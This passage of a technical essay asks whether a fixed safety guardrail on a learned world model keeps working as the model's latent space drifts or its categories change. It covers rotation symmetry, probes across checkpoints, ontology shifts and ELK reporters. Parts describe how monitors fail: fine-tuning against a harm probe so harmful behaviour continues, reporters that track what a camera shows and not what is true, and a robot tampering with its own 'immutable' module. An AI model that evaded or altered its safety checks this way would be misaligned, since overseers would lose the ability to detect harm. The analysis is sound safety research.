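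Data from the planner's own behaviour did help in this case. With 500 synthetic labels, all on previously recorded behaviour, hard search opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs. When half of the labels instead covered trajectories the planner had produced, it opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, and the average score rose from 504 to 834. Labelling the planner's proposals may therefore be more useful for a guardrail's readout than the mixed results for world models suggest, but the evidence comes from one task with few runs.

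Direct evidence on learned safety costs is scarcer. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) finds support for the claim that selecting plans exposes planners to model errors, but notes that the studies do not isolate the world model as the cause of every later failure. The closest test of a guardrail is in Younger's *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026). In that simulation, a robot drives to goals among hazards, and a network uses the latent state of a JEPA to estimate the distance to the nearest hazard. All planners treat this estimate as a constraint on every predicted step, and an episode ends at the first violation.

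In the main comparison, the sampling planners and a hybrid method each ended between a fifth and a quarter of their episodes in a violation. For each planner, 93 to 98 percent of these violations followed a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. The robot carried out such plans because it had no fallback. With 128 times as many samples, the number of violations that the model had not predicted rose from 5 to 7 for MPPI and from 6 to 13 for CEM, in 720 episodes each. The optimizer's curse implies an increase, but these numbers are too small to establish one.

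Younger's results show that a learned guardrail can work despite selection, but the conditions were favourable. The training data contained violations, the robot had only two controls, and its observations included a direct measurement of the distance to the hazards, which a guardrail using camera images would have to infer.

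## A fixed cost on a latent space that keeps changing

Engineers fit the knife robot's distance readout to the encoder as it is at the time. LeCun wants the guardrail to stay fixed after that while the world model keeps learning. If that learning causes latent drift, the guardrail can stop measuring distance even though nobody has altered it.

### Byrnes's question

In LeCun's lecture slides (2022), the intrinsic cost and the critic take the same state as input. When training changes what that state represents, it can adapt the critic to the change but not the intrinsic cost.

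Byrnes raised the problem in the comments under his post on LeCun's paper. A commenter had pointed out that the intrinsic cost takes latent variables as input, not raw camera images as Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes replied that this might make labelling much harder, because people can rate a video frame, but a latent state also encodes how the system conceptualises the scene. For example, if someone feels physically good but is psychologically distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the latent state represents. He then asked how an immutable module could work on variables that self-supervised learning keeps changing, and said he was confused about this.

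One writer replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that people would change an "immutable" module very slowly and cautiously, between versions of the system. On this view, the world model can also learn slowly enough for the critic, the interpretability tools and people's understanding to keep up. Its higher levels might have to stay practically fixed within a version, and perhaps change little over five years. The writer also suggested training separate networks to translate latent states into text, but did not know how to train them alongside the critic.

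*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that grew out of the discussion, raises the separate worry that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the "immutable" module. LeCun seems not to have answered Byrnes's question in public.

### A rotation that leaves the loss unchanged

The training loss does not keep the latent space fixed. The clearest case is LeWM, the small JEPA from the planning experiments. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) train it with only the prediction error and a regulariser called SIGReg, which prevents collapse by pushing the latent states towards a Gaussian with the same bell curve in every direction. They compute SIGReg by projecting a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions, measuring how far the projected values depart from a standard bell curve in each, and averaging the results.

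Now rotate every latent state by the same rotation R. The new encoder is E′(x) = R E(x). The matching predictor undoes the rotation, predicts as before and rotates the result: f′(z, a) = R f(R⁻¹z, a). A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the prediction error stays the same:

   ‖ R f(E(x(t)), a(t)) − R E(x(t+1)) ‖² = ‖ f(E(x(t)), a(t)) − E(x(t+1)) ‖²

Rotating the latent space also leaves the SIGReg loss unchanged, apart from random variation in the directions it samples, because an isotropic Gaussian is still isotropic after a rotation. The VICReg loss is also unchanged by rotation once the latent components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

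*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) considers an idealised world in which the true variables z are independent and Gaussian, and each next state is the current state scaled down slightly, plus Gaussian noise. Training pulls the latent states of successive observations together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. The paper proves that the loss then reaches its minimum exactly when the latent state is Qz, where Q is any rotation or reflection. Minimising the loss therefore determines the latent state except for the choice of Q, because every Q gives the same minimum.

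To see what this does to a guardrail, take a latent state with two coordinates. The first stands for how close the blade is to a person and the second for how bright the kitchen is, with zero as the average of each. The guardrail flags any state whose first coordinate is above 0.5. A rotation by 60 degrees turns the first coordinate into

   0.5 · (first) − 0.87 · (second)

| Situation | Latent state before | Flagged? | Latent state after | Flagged? |
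|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade close to a person, ordinary light (harmful) | (0.90, 0.10) | Yes | (0.36, 0.83) | No |
| Blade at an ordinary distance, dark kitchen (safe) | (0.10, −0.90) | No | (0.83, −0.36) | Yes |

The guardrail now partly measures darkness. Smaller rotations are enough to affect cases nearer the threshold. For example, the guardrail misses a harmful state at (0.6, 0.5) after a rotation of just over 10 degrees.

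Counting alarms would not reveal the change. In a round Gaussian cloud, about 31 percent of states lie above 0.5 on the first coordinate, and the same is true after any rotation. But after a rotation of 60 degrees, the guardrail misses about 47 percent of the states it used to flag and flags an equal number of harmless states instead.

Task performance would not reveal it either. Maes and colleagues' planner minimises the squared distance between the last predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. The same encoder produces both, so when the latent space rotates, the distance between them stays the same and the robot reaches its goals as well as before.

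Klindt and colleagues regard the rotation as an unavoidable symmetry. They prove that planning in the learned latent space gives the same plan as planning on the true variables, provided the costs are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotation doesn't change their values. A threshold on one coordinate is not rotation-invariant. The only rotation-invariant functions of a single latent state are those that depend only on its distance from the origin. A guardrail based on that distance could penalise unusual situations in general, but it could not single out a blade near a person.

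The loss also permits more complex drift than rotation. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models (2026)* points out that SIGReg constrains the overall distribution of latent states but does not fix their local geometry, so training could stretch one region and squeeze another. Klindt and colleagues note that a flexible predictor could absorb a nonlinear distortion of the encoder, although in their test a trained predictor did not noticeably worsen recovery of the true variables. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) apply the same constraint to a newer world model that also learns to propose actions.

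### A frozen actor on a changing world model

The rotation argument proves that the latent space can drift without raising the loss, but not that training will make it drift. Gradient descent takes small steps from the current weights, and the loss neither pushes the latent space towards a rotation nor pulls it back after one. Two models trained from different random starting weights should not be expected to share coordinates, so a guardrail fitted to one should not work on the other. Experiments are needed to measure how far a single model drifts as it continues to learn.

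The most relevant study, *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), measured which parts of an agent stop working when it learns new tasks. The agent was a DreamerV3, whose actor trains on rollouts from a world model, in this case one with 17 million parameters. It learned puzzles in small grid worlds one after another. Unlike a JEPA, DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct the camera image, which further ties its latent states to what the camera shows.

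In one test, Nijjer froze the actor after it had mastered the first puzzle, then trained the world model on a second puzzle without any data from the first. Another test tracked the reward head, which estimates reward from the latent state and so resembles a cost with the sign reversed. The head and the world model kept training together on data that included everything the agent had experienced (full replay).

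| Part | Trained along with the world model? | Old data in training? | Result for three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, first puzzle | No | No | Score of 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07 |
| Actor, first puzzle | Yes | No | Score of 0.0, 0.27 and 0.12 |
| Reward head, an earlier puzzle | Yes | Yes | 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 of its original discrimination |

A competent actor scores about 0.96 on the first puzzle, so freezing the actor's weights did not protect the skill at all. The reward head kept all of its discrimination, which is the reward predicted at moments of real success minus the reward predicted at moments without success. The head that predicts the end of an episode also held up, at 0.95 to 1.0. This head is the part most like a failure classifier, since stepping into lava ends an episode.

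The rows with the frozen actor and the reward head differ both in whether the part was frozen or co-trained and in whether the world model saw old data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Without old data, the world model may have lost all its information about the first puzzle. The actor would then have failed because that information was missing rather than because it was encoded differently.

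In Nijjer's experiments on frozen parts with full replay, the latent space still drifted. By the end, the margin by which a frozen actor preferred its original actions had fallen to −0.25 on one old task, compared with +4.5 and +2.7 on two more stable tasks. Yet when Nijjer stored a frozen actor for each of four tasks and always selected the right one, all five seeds passed every task, though the hardest was close to the pass mark. Replaying old data therefore seems to limit drift considerably without stopping it.

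These tests froze an actor rather than a cost. An actor may be more fragile than a readout of distance, because one bad action can ruin an episode. A guardrail with a sharp threshold might be just as fragile. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would freeze a harm cost and then continue to train the JEPA that produces its inputs.

### Probes carried across checkpoints

Language models provide further evidence because researchers often fit probes to them. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal numbers. It resembles a guardrail's readout, and researchers can test whether a probe fitted at one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) still works at another.

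Several tests found considerable stability:

- **Changing personas.** *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* reports on truth probes refitted after a model had been fine-tuned on each of 30 personas. The refitted probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, which corresponds to an angle of 14 degrees.
- **Turning a base model into an assistant.** Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes on the part of the prompt containing the text to be judged moved between versions with little loss. The position where the model forms its answer changed much more.
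- **Long pretraining.** *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances (2026)* tested probes that forecast how well a model will do on benchmarks. One fitted to the model Apertus-8B at step 400,000 still reached an AUROC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A more elaborate probe, which also trained small additions to the network's weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

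A 14-degree shift would matter mainly for borderline cases. In the two-coordinate example, the harmful state at (0.9, 0.1) would still score 0.85, but the one at (0.6, 0.5) would drop to 0.46 and the guardrail would miss it.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke a small language model's internal states down into a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time, and followed them through 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. By the end, the overlap with the features active at the start had fallen to 0.716, a turnover of about 28 percent. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number found in at least one of the two sets, so if the sets are equally large, about one in six of the original features had dropped out.

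Du and colleagues nevertheless call the drift small and gradual. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in an early layer and 0.060 near the output, and most of the features that grew concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks. This suggests that a readout of problem content from an early layer might keep working when one near the output would not. But they trained the dictionary on data from all the checkpoints, including the last, so their study does not test a readout fitted at the start and then kept fixed.

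Drift can be much larger when training works against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability (2026)*, researchers fine-tuned language models to lower the score of a probe that detects harmful answers. With a frozen probe, the score fell while the harmful behaviour largely continued. When they refitted the probe after every update, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees, the probe kept working, and the models became much less harmful. LeCun's world model is not under this pressure as long as its training loss leaves out the guardrail cost. If engineers trained the encoder to reduce that cost, it could learn to represent harmful situations as harmless.

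One alarming result deserves less weight. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a drift of about one degree reduces a toxicity classifier to guessing. The paper simulated drift, for example by adding random noise to each text's vector, rather than updating a model. Noise of 0.02 per coordinate in 896 dimensions has a length of about 0.02 · √896 = 0.6, which turns a vector of length one by about 31 degrees. Independent noise also destroys information, while a real update may move it in a consistent way, so that refitting the classifier can recover it.

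Readouts seem to keep working fairly well after moderate updates to a large pretrained model. In principle, a language model's internal states could also rotate without changing its loss, if all the layers changed to match, so these results show that drift can stay small in practice even when the loss doesn't prevent it. They are weaker evidence that readouts would keep working in a household robot that moves to a new kitchen and learns mainly from new data, which is closer to Nijjer's frozen actor.

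### What each way out gives up

Engineers can stop the latent space from changing, let the guardrail change with it, correct the guardrail from time to time, or give the coordinates a fixed meaning.

| Approach | What stays fixed | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the encoder | The latent state for each observation | Learning new distinctions |
| Train the cost with the model | At most the labelled examples | An immutable cost, and storage for old data |
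| Refit after each update | The cost between updates | Continuous learning |
| Anchor the latent space | The meaning of each coordinate, up to order and sign | Generality, since it needs assumptions about the world |

**Freezing the encoder** is already common. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy (2026)* lists DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2, a video world model, among systems that use a frozen or slowly updated latent space. The predictor can still learn, and because its targets no longer change, its predictions keep the same meaning, apart from prediction error. But freezing also preserves the encoder's omissions, so an encoder that doesn't represent people's arms won't learn to.

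Using a frozen pretrained encoder can also slow planning. Maes and colleagues' model, which trains its own encoder, plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders, because it describes each image with about 200 times fewer units than DINO-WM. Freezing the entire world model does more harm. When Nijjer tried it, the agent never learned the second puzzle, because its actor trains only on the world model's predictions and the frozen model could predict only the first puzzle. Nijjer ran this test with one seed and stopped it early, so the result is only a rough indication.

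**Training the cost along with the model** worked well for Nijjer's reward heads, but a game supplies the reward automatically at every step. For harm, people have to supply the labels, and the system has to keep the old examples. It should store them as camera images, since a stored latent state matches only the version of the encoder that produced it. LeCun's critic has the same problem if its memory contains latent states, because the older ones become misleading as the latent space drifts.

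This approach gives up immutability, but designers could keep part of its protection by fixing the labelled examples instead of the function. The cost function would then change with every update, but it would always have to classify the same recorded scenes correctly. Its classification of other scenes could still change.

**Refitting after each update** sometimes needs no new labels. If the drift is a rotation, engineers can run a set of stored images through both the old and the new encoder and find the rotation S that best maps the new latent states onto the old ones:

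   minimise Σ ‖ S E_new(xᵢ) − E_old(xᵢ) ‖² over all rotations S

The guardrail then computes C_guard(S z) for each predicted state z, so C_guard itself does not need to change. In the example, S rotates states back by 60 degrees, which returns (0.36, 0.83) to (0.90, 0.10). If the drift were an exact rotation, 192 images with sufficiently different latent states would determine S for a latent state of 192 numbers. More images would help average out small departures from an exact rotation.

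In practice, encoders trained on images from an agent carrying out its task may differ by more than a rotation. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-jointed arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian pattern that their theorem assumes, a linear function of the true angles explained up to 95 percent of the variation in the latent state. When the images came from an agent carrying out its task, a linear function never explained more than half. Even if the average mismatch after fitting S is small, the few images with a person near the blade can still match badly.

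Engineers can then refit the readout itself on labelled examples. The researchers who trained against probes reused the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, running them through the current model each time to get new internal states. A guardrail would also need a new conformal threshold, because the old model's errors do not bound the new model's. Until engineers finish both steps, the robot has to run on the old version or stop. It therefore learns in versions, much as the reply to Byrnes proposed. If the robot learns slowly, engineers can keep up with the refitting more easily, but small drifts still add up if nobody refits.

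**Anchoring the latent space** needs information from outside the distribution of latent states. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no criterion based only on that distribution can detect a rotation of a round Gaussian cloud. They use information about which observed variables, such as pixels, each latent coordinate affects. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the blade's closeness to a person affects 20 of them, and the brightness of the kitchen affects all 100. If closeness and brightness each have their own coordinate, there are 120 dependencies. If a rotation mixes them, both coordinates affect all 100 pixels, so there are 200 dependencies. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

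Zheng and colleagues prove that this method recovers each variable of the world separately, up to order and sign. The proof assumes that the latent state is already a rotation of the true variables, that no two variables affect exactly the same pixels, and that their effects do not cancel out. The method can start from a trained model, so engineers could apply it after every update.

With a fixed guardrail, someone would still need to match the order and signs of the coordinates. If the two coordinates swap places and one changes sign, the harmful state (0.90, 0.10) becomes (0.10, −0.90), which the guardrail does not flag. In this example, one recorded situation with a known latent state is enough to find the correct order and signs.

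Another kind of anchor limits how far an update may move the model, but limiting changes to its outputs evidently does not keep its internal states stable. The training against probes penalized changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests, yet the probe still turned by up to 90 degrees. Engineers can also tie latent states to measured quantities during training, as *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes (2025)* does with an added probe loss. All these repairs depend on the updated model still making the old distinctions in some form, because re-mapping cannot restore a category that the model has stopped using.

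## When the model's categories change

Further training can change both the distinctions a world model makes and the coordinates that encode them. In an ontology shift, the model splits, merges or drops categories that the designers used to define the guardrail cost.

Let E_old and E_new be the encoder before and after an update. After latent drift, some map S carries the new latent states onto the old ones:

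   S(E_new(x)) = E_old(x) for every situation x

The guardrail can then keep computing its old cost on S(z). No such map exists if the update gives one latent state to two situations that the old encoder kept apart, because S would have to return two values for the same input. Engineers can still recover the old cost if it was the same for both situations, as when the model stops distinguishing red aprons from blue ones. The guardrail fails if the two situations had different costs.

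### A trolley and a blanket

Suppose a self-driving serving trolley shares the kitchen with the knife robot. After further training, the model represents both people and trolleys as a "moving obstacle" with a position and a speed. The guardrail requires the blade to stay at least a metre from people, but not from trolleys. Before the further training, a person and a trolley each 0.6 metres from the blade had guardrail costs of 0.4 and 0. Now they have the same latent state, so any cost computed on latent states is the same for both.

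Engineers can choose the higher value, and then the robot also has to stay a metre away from trolleys. This is safe wherever stopping is harmless. If they fit a new readout of the cost to recorded data by minimising squared error, it will predict the average, which is 0.04 with one person for every nine trolleys. At a weight of λ = 10 the penalty is 0.4, far below the 3 units of task cost that the detour adds, so the planner moves the blade past the obstacle even when it is a person.

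Training can also add a distinction. Suppose the new model puts people lying under a blanket in a separate region of the latent space, because they move so differently from people standing up. The fixed readout was never fitted to that region, so it may fail to detect someone lying under a blanket near the blade.

This model has lost no information, and a map back to the old categories may well exist. If the old encoder recognised covered people, engineers can find the map by running both encoders on recent images that include blankets. If it did not, the old cost has no correct value to carry over, and the stored images are consistent both with a map that sends the new region to "person" and with one that sends it to "cushion". For a covered person 0.6 metres from the blade, the first map gives a cost of 0.4 and the second gives 0, so someone has to label the new category to decide which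 map to use.

A comment on the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* generalizes this. If two possible settings agree on every labelled case but differ on the right answer for a new one, a classifier that must never wrongly approve has to refuse the new case. The robot would therefore have to treat every unfamiliar object as a person until someone has labelled it.

### De Blanc's map between two models

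Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a way to carry a goal from an agent's old model to a new one. The goal is a utility function, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The programmers assigned a utility to every state of the old model, but those utilities are undefined in the more accurate model that the agent later adopts.

Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A map φ gives, for each new state j, a probability φ(i, j) for every old state i. The new utility is then an average of old ones:

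   U_new(j) = Σ φ(i, j) · U_old(i), summed over the old states i

De Blanc chooses φ together with a map ψ in the opposite direction. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the two models exchanged, and translated states should lead to the same sensor readings:

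   ψ T_old^x φ ≈ T_new^x and φ T_new^x ψ ≈ T_old^x, for every action x

   A_old φ ≈ A_new and A_new ψ ≈ A_old

A search program then looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds a guardrail cost to the example, set at 1 on the old cell 3 because a person sits beside that cell.

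| New cell | Old cells it maps to | Utility carried across | Guardrail cost carried across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal is unchanged, but the guardrail cost of the middle cell becomes 0.5, which is wrong whether or not the cell is beside the person. A constraint that forbids any positive cost would keep the robot out of the cell, while a penalty might let it through.

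De Blanc also requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so harm has no influence on it. If the old model had separate states for a person and a trolley with identical movements and sensor readings, swapping the two in the map would leave the mismatch unchanged, and the guardrail could protect the trolley instead of the person. For the merged "moving obstacle", the procedure would return some mixture of person and trolley. The procedure always produces a map, although a large remaining mismatch would suggest that the map is poor.

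De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous states, which a JEPA has. Unlike de Blanc's agent, engineers can run both encoders on the same images, so they don't have to infer the match between the models from their structure alone.

### A cost with nothing left to measure

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a goal that refers to something the new model does not contain. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to maximise diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent can consider only hypotheses in which everything is made of atoms without nuclei. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, its simplest remaining explanation is that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating the results. The agent then plans for the universe it believes contains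 that computer, and places no value on diamonds made of protons and neutrons.

We would want the agent to conclude that carbon "really" is a nucleus with six protons and to carry its goal over. The article calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it.

The equivalent failure for the knife robot would attract less attention. Its readout might compute the distance to every person in the predicted state and take the smallest. If the new model has no category for people, there are no distances to compare, and the usual programming convention makes the smallest one infinite. Since max(0, 1 − ∞) = 0, every plan then has a guardrail cost of zero. A readout that returned an error when its category was missing would be much safer, but an ordinary trained network returns a number for any input.

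According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds is enough to cause it. For a household robot, such a change in representation is the more plausible danger, because its training rewards compact descriptions that predict well.

One remedy, which would probably work for the blanket, is for the robot to send the programmers the image and stop until they answer. But it would first have to detect that its categories had changed, and in a more advanced system the shift might also affect the category "programmer". Another remedy is to build the world model in a language with explicit categories that people can look up, which LeCun's latent states lack. People might still have to inspect the model again after every shift.

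Rebinding can also involve a value judgment. The article compares a diamond maximiser having to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to people deciding how far chimpanzees count as persons. Once a category splits into parts, somebody has to decide which combinations of those parts still deserve protection.

### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a mismatch exists even before any update, because people's values are functions of latent variables in their own models of the world. Someone who wants others to be happy cares about their actual happiness, which no observation fully reveals, rather than about smiling faces or the positions of atoms. But happiness is a variable in that person's model and may not correspond to anything in another model or in the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness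 of ghosts.

People care about variables in their own model of the world, and the problem is to find which variables, if any, correspond to them in the world itself or in another model. An AI that uses the human's model may predict badly, but if it uses a better model, the inputs to the human's values may be undefined.

A guardrail's readout is meant to point from what its designers mean by "person" to a region of the latent space, and an ontology shift breaks that connection. The connection is easier to restore for some concepts than for others. Any model that predicts a kitchen well must track bodies, so it should contain something close to their distance from the blade. Pain, which LeCun would like to include in the intrinsic cost, is much harder to locate, because a person hiding pain can look the same as a person who feels none.

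A capable model is more likely to have a variable that matches what people mean by "person" or "pain", but the guardrail can't protect anyone until someone finds that variable and computes the cost on it.

One commenter on the post objects to imposing from outside a general method for matching models. People constantly revise their own categories, and the commenter thinks an AI should learn which ways of carrying their values over to the new categories they would endorse. On this view, the guardrail's designers, rather than a similarity formula, should decide whether a new category counts as a person.

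### Reporters that fail on a better model

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study a system very much like LeCun's. To protect a diamond, it predicts what a camera will show after each possible action sequence and searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans leave a fake diamond in front of the camera, so the video looks normal even though the predictor may internally represent the diamond as fake.

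One proposed fix is a reporter, a network that uses the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Engineers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Two very different reporters fit these cases equally well: a direct translator, which computes the answer from the predictor's own representation of the diamond, and a human simulator, which computes what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

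A guardrail's readout could have the same fault. Suppose every person near the blade in the training data was visible to the camera. One readout might estimate where the person's body is, and another whether an observer would see someone near the blade. They differ only when the robot opens a cupboard door that hides the person. The latent state may still encode the person's position, but the second readout indicates that nobody is close.

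Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator depends on many details of the predictor, so many changes would turn its answers into gibberish. A human simulator needs only the variables that represent the video, so it continues to give consistent answers after far more changes. Engineers who prefer the readout that best survives updates may therefore select the one that measures how things look.

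The report considers penalising reporters that work with many predictors, but notes that a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the expected predictor and giving nonsensical answers for any other. People could also learn the predictor's model and use it to label cases, but the model that predicts best may have discarded concepts such as "diamond". Christiano and colleagues expect mismatches to be messy and think a clean change from objects to atoms is unlikely.

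Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discussed a remedy similar to the advice to Byrnes about learning slowly. Engineers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors and adjust the reporter a little each time. This could fail if a predictor begins to use a second, fundamentally different way of predicting. Even while the new method has little weight in the forecast, translating it correctly requires a whole new part of the reporter, and it may be simpler for that part to simulate a human instead. As the new method takes over, the reporter's answers come to reflect how things appear to a human, even though no single update was large.

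These are worst-case arguments, and the report doesn't estimate how often real networks behave this way. It rejects any method that fails in at least one plausible scenario. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and the report leaves open whether matching categories makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

Its answer to borderline cases is more encouraging for guardrails. A safe system might only need to answer unambiguous questions correctly, because once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. A guardrail could refuse the unclear cases and leave the question of chimpanzees to people. But the person under the blanket is an unambiguous case, so the guardrail still has to get it right.

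### The case for stable categories

Wentworth also gives a reason to expect many categories to survive. "Tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an alien with a very different model could recognise that pattern. More generally, the natural abstraction hypothesis is that different learning systems should arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because the same summaries of the world are useful for prediction. AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers why the hypothesis matters and discusses unnatural abstractions in humans.

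If the hypothesis holds for "person", training should tend to preserve the category. People stop, turn round and reach for things in ways that trolleys do not, so a model that merges the two categories predicts less accurately. A model would then be most likely to merge them if it were small or had seen little human behaviour.

The closest large-scale tests compare separately trained networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

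*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual scores exaggerate the trend towards convergence. Wide networks can score well even when their representations are unrelated, and deep networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which inputs belonged together, recomputed the scores to find the level expected by chance, and counted only similarity above it. Most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. The models still agreed on which inputs are near neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

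In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare, as well as in scale.

Agreement on neighbours alone would not protect a fixed guardrail. Suppose one latent coordinate gives the distance from the blade to a person, and the guardrail flags values below 1. An update stretches the coordinate unevenly:

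| Real distance | Old coordinate | New coordinate | Nearest neighbour in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 m |
| 0.9 m | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 m |
| 1.1 m | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 m |
| 2.0 m | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 m |

Each situation has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so their similarity score is perfect, but the guardrail now misses the person at 0.9 metres. Refitting the readout would fix this, because the order of the situations has not changed. Shared neighbourhoods are therefore useful to engineers who refit the readout, but they give much weaker support to LeCun's immutable cost.

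### Convergence in world models

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on world models in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained DINO-WM predictors on top of different frozen image encoders in five simulated environments, including a maze and a rope task. They then measured how much the nearest neighbours of each predictor's internal states overlapped with those in a reference model.

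Similarity usually fell when a newly trained predictor first transformed the encoder's output, then often rose again between the first and tenth rounds of training. Predictors built on transformer encoders (a common modern architecture) grew more alike, while the one built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, remained different from the others. The ResNet-based model also planned worst on most tasks, succeeding in 26 percent of PushT trials, compared with 90 percent for the reference model. Li and colleagues also joined layers from two trained predictors with a small adapter, and for several pairs the combined model still planned well.

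The experiment is evidence that learning to predict the same environment can make different models more similar. However, the encoders never changed, so it could not show an encoder merging or splitting categories. The environments also contained no people, and similarity was partly independent of how well a model planned.

Some of the similarity between networks may also come from sharing an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a global similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained networks agreed mainly in the layers that process the input, and this agreement did not extend to the later computation, which a guardrail that reads predicted states also depends on.

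### Whether the shared concepts include harm

Representing bodies, objects and movement helps a model make predictions, so there is a fair chance that the category used by a guardrail based on physical distance can be found again after an update. There is less reason to expect this for harm in general, as the example of water and bleach showed.

Familiar concepts can also fail to cover unusual examples. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether four language models group related concepts together. Three did so reliably for concepts linked by topic, but only one did for synonyms with different wording. The paper suggests that shared patterns in the training text explain much of the agreement. A person under a blanket is something like a visual synonym, since the same thing looks different. Models could agree on "person"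 for everyone standing in plain view but disagree about the person under the blanket.

Two models could also agree on the wrong category. If both represent "upright moving figure" rather than "person", their representations would look very similar, and both would miss somebody lying on the floor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone does not establish what a representation is about, and that researchers should study how the system uses it.

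An average similarity score, like an average prediction error, can hide disagreement about the few situations in which a person is close to the blade.

### Category changes measured during training

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) directly measures how a language model's features change during training. It trains a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features for two or three checkpoints, to show whether each feature exists in one checkpoint or several. Between the Pythia model's checkpoints at about 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training text, features that responded to particular words gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. Some early features faded, while detectors for grammar appeared and grew stronger.

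The features kept changing after the model's accuracy levelled off, so a stable task score doesn't mean the categories are stable. But these checkpoints span most of the model's training, and designers would normally fit a guardrail to a far more mature model. The gradual drift that Du and colleagues found during reinforcement learning is a better guide to later updates.

There is little evidence from world models. Li and colleagues kept their encoders frozen, and Nijjer's test of a frozen actor could not distinguish lost categories from ones that had only moved. De Blanc's method has a result for a corridor of five cells. Ontology identification, the pointers problem and the report on latent knowledge rely on arguments and invented examples. No published experiment seems to have tracked a category such as "person near a blade" as a world model continued training, so nobody knows how often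 a guardrail would lose that category.

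## Which warning signals notice the failure

A robot can compute some warning signals as it runs, without labels or knowledge of the true state of the world. Researchers have built three of them into safety filters that work on latent states: the disagreement between several predictors, the gap between the safety value and its own training target, and the error of the predicted latent state once the next observation arrives. Of the three, the robot can compute only disagreement for a predicted future, because the other two need an observation from after the action and so measure how well the model has done so far.

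### Disagreement between predictors

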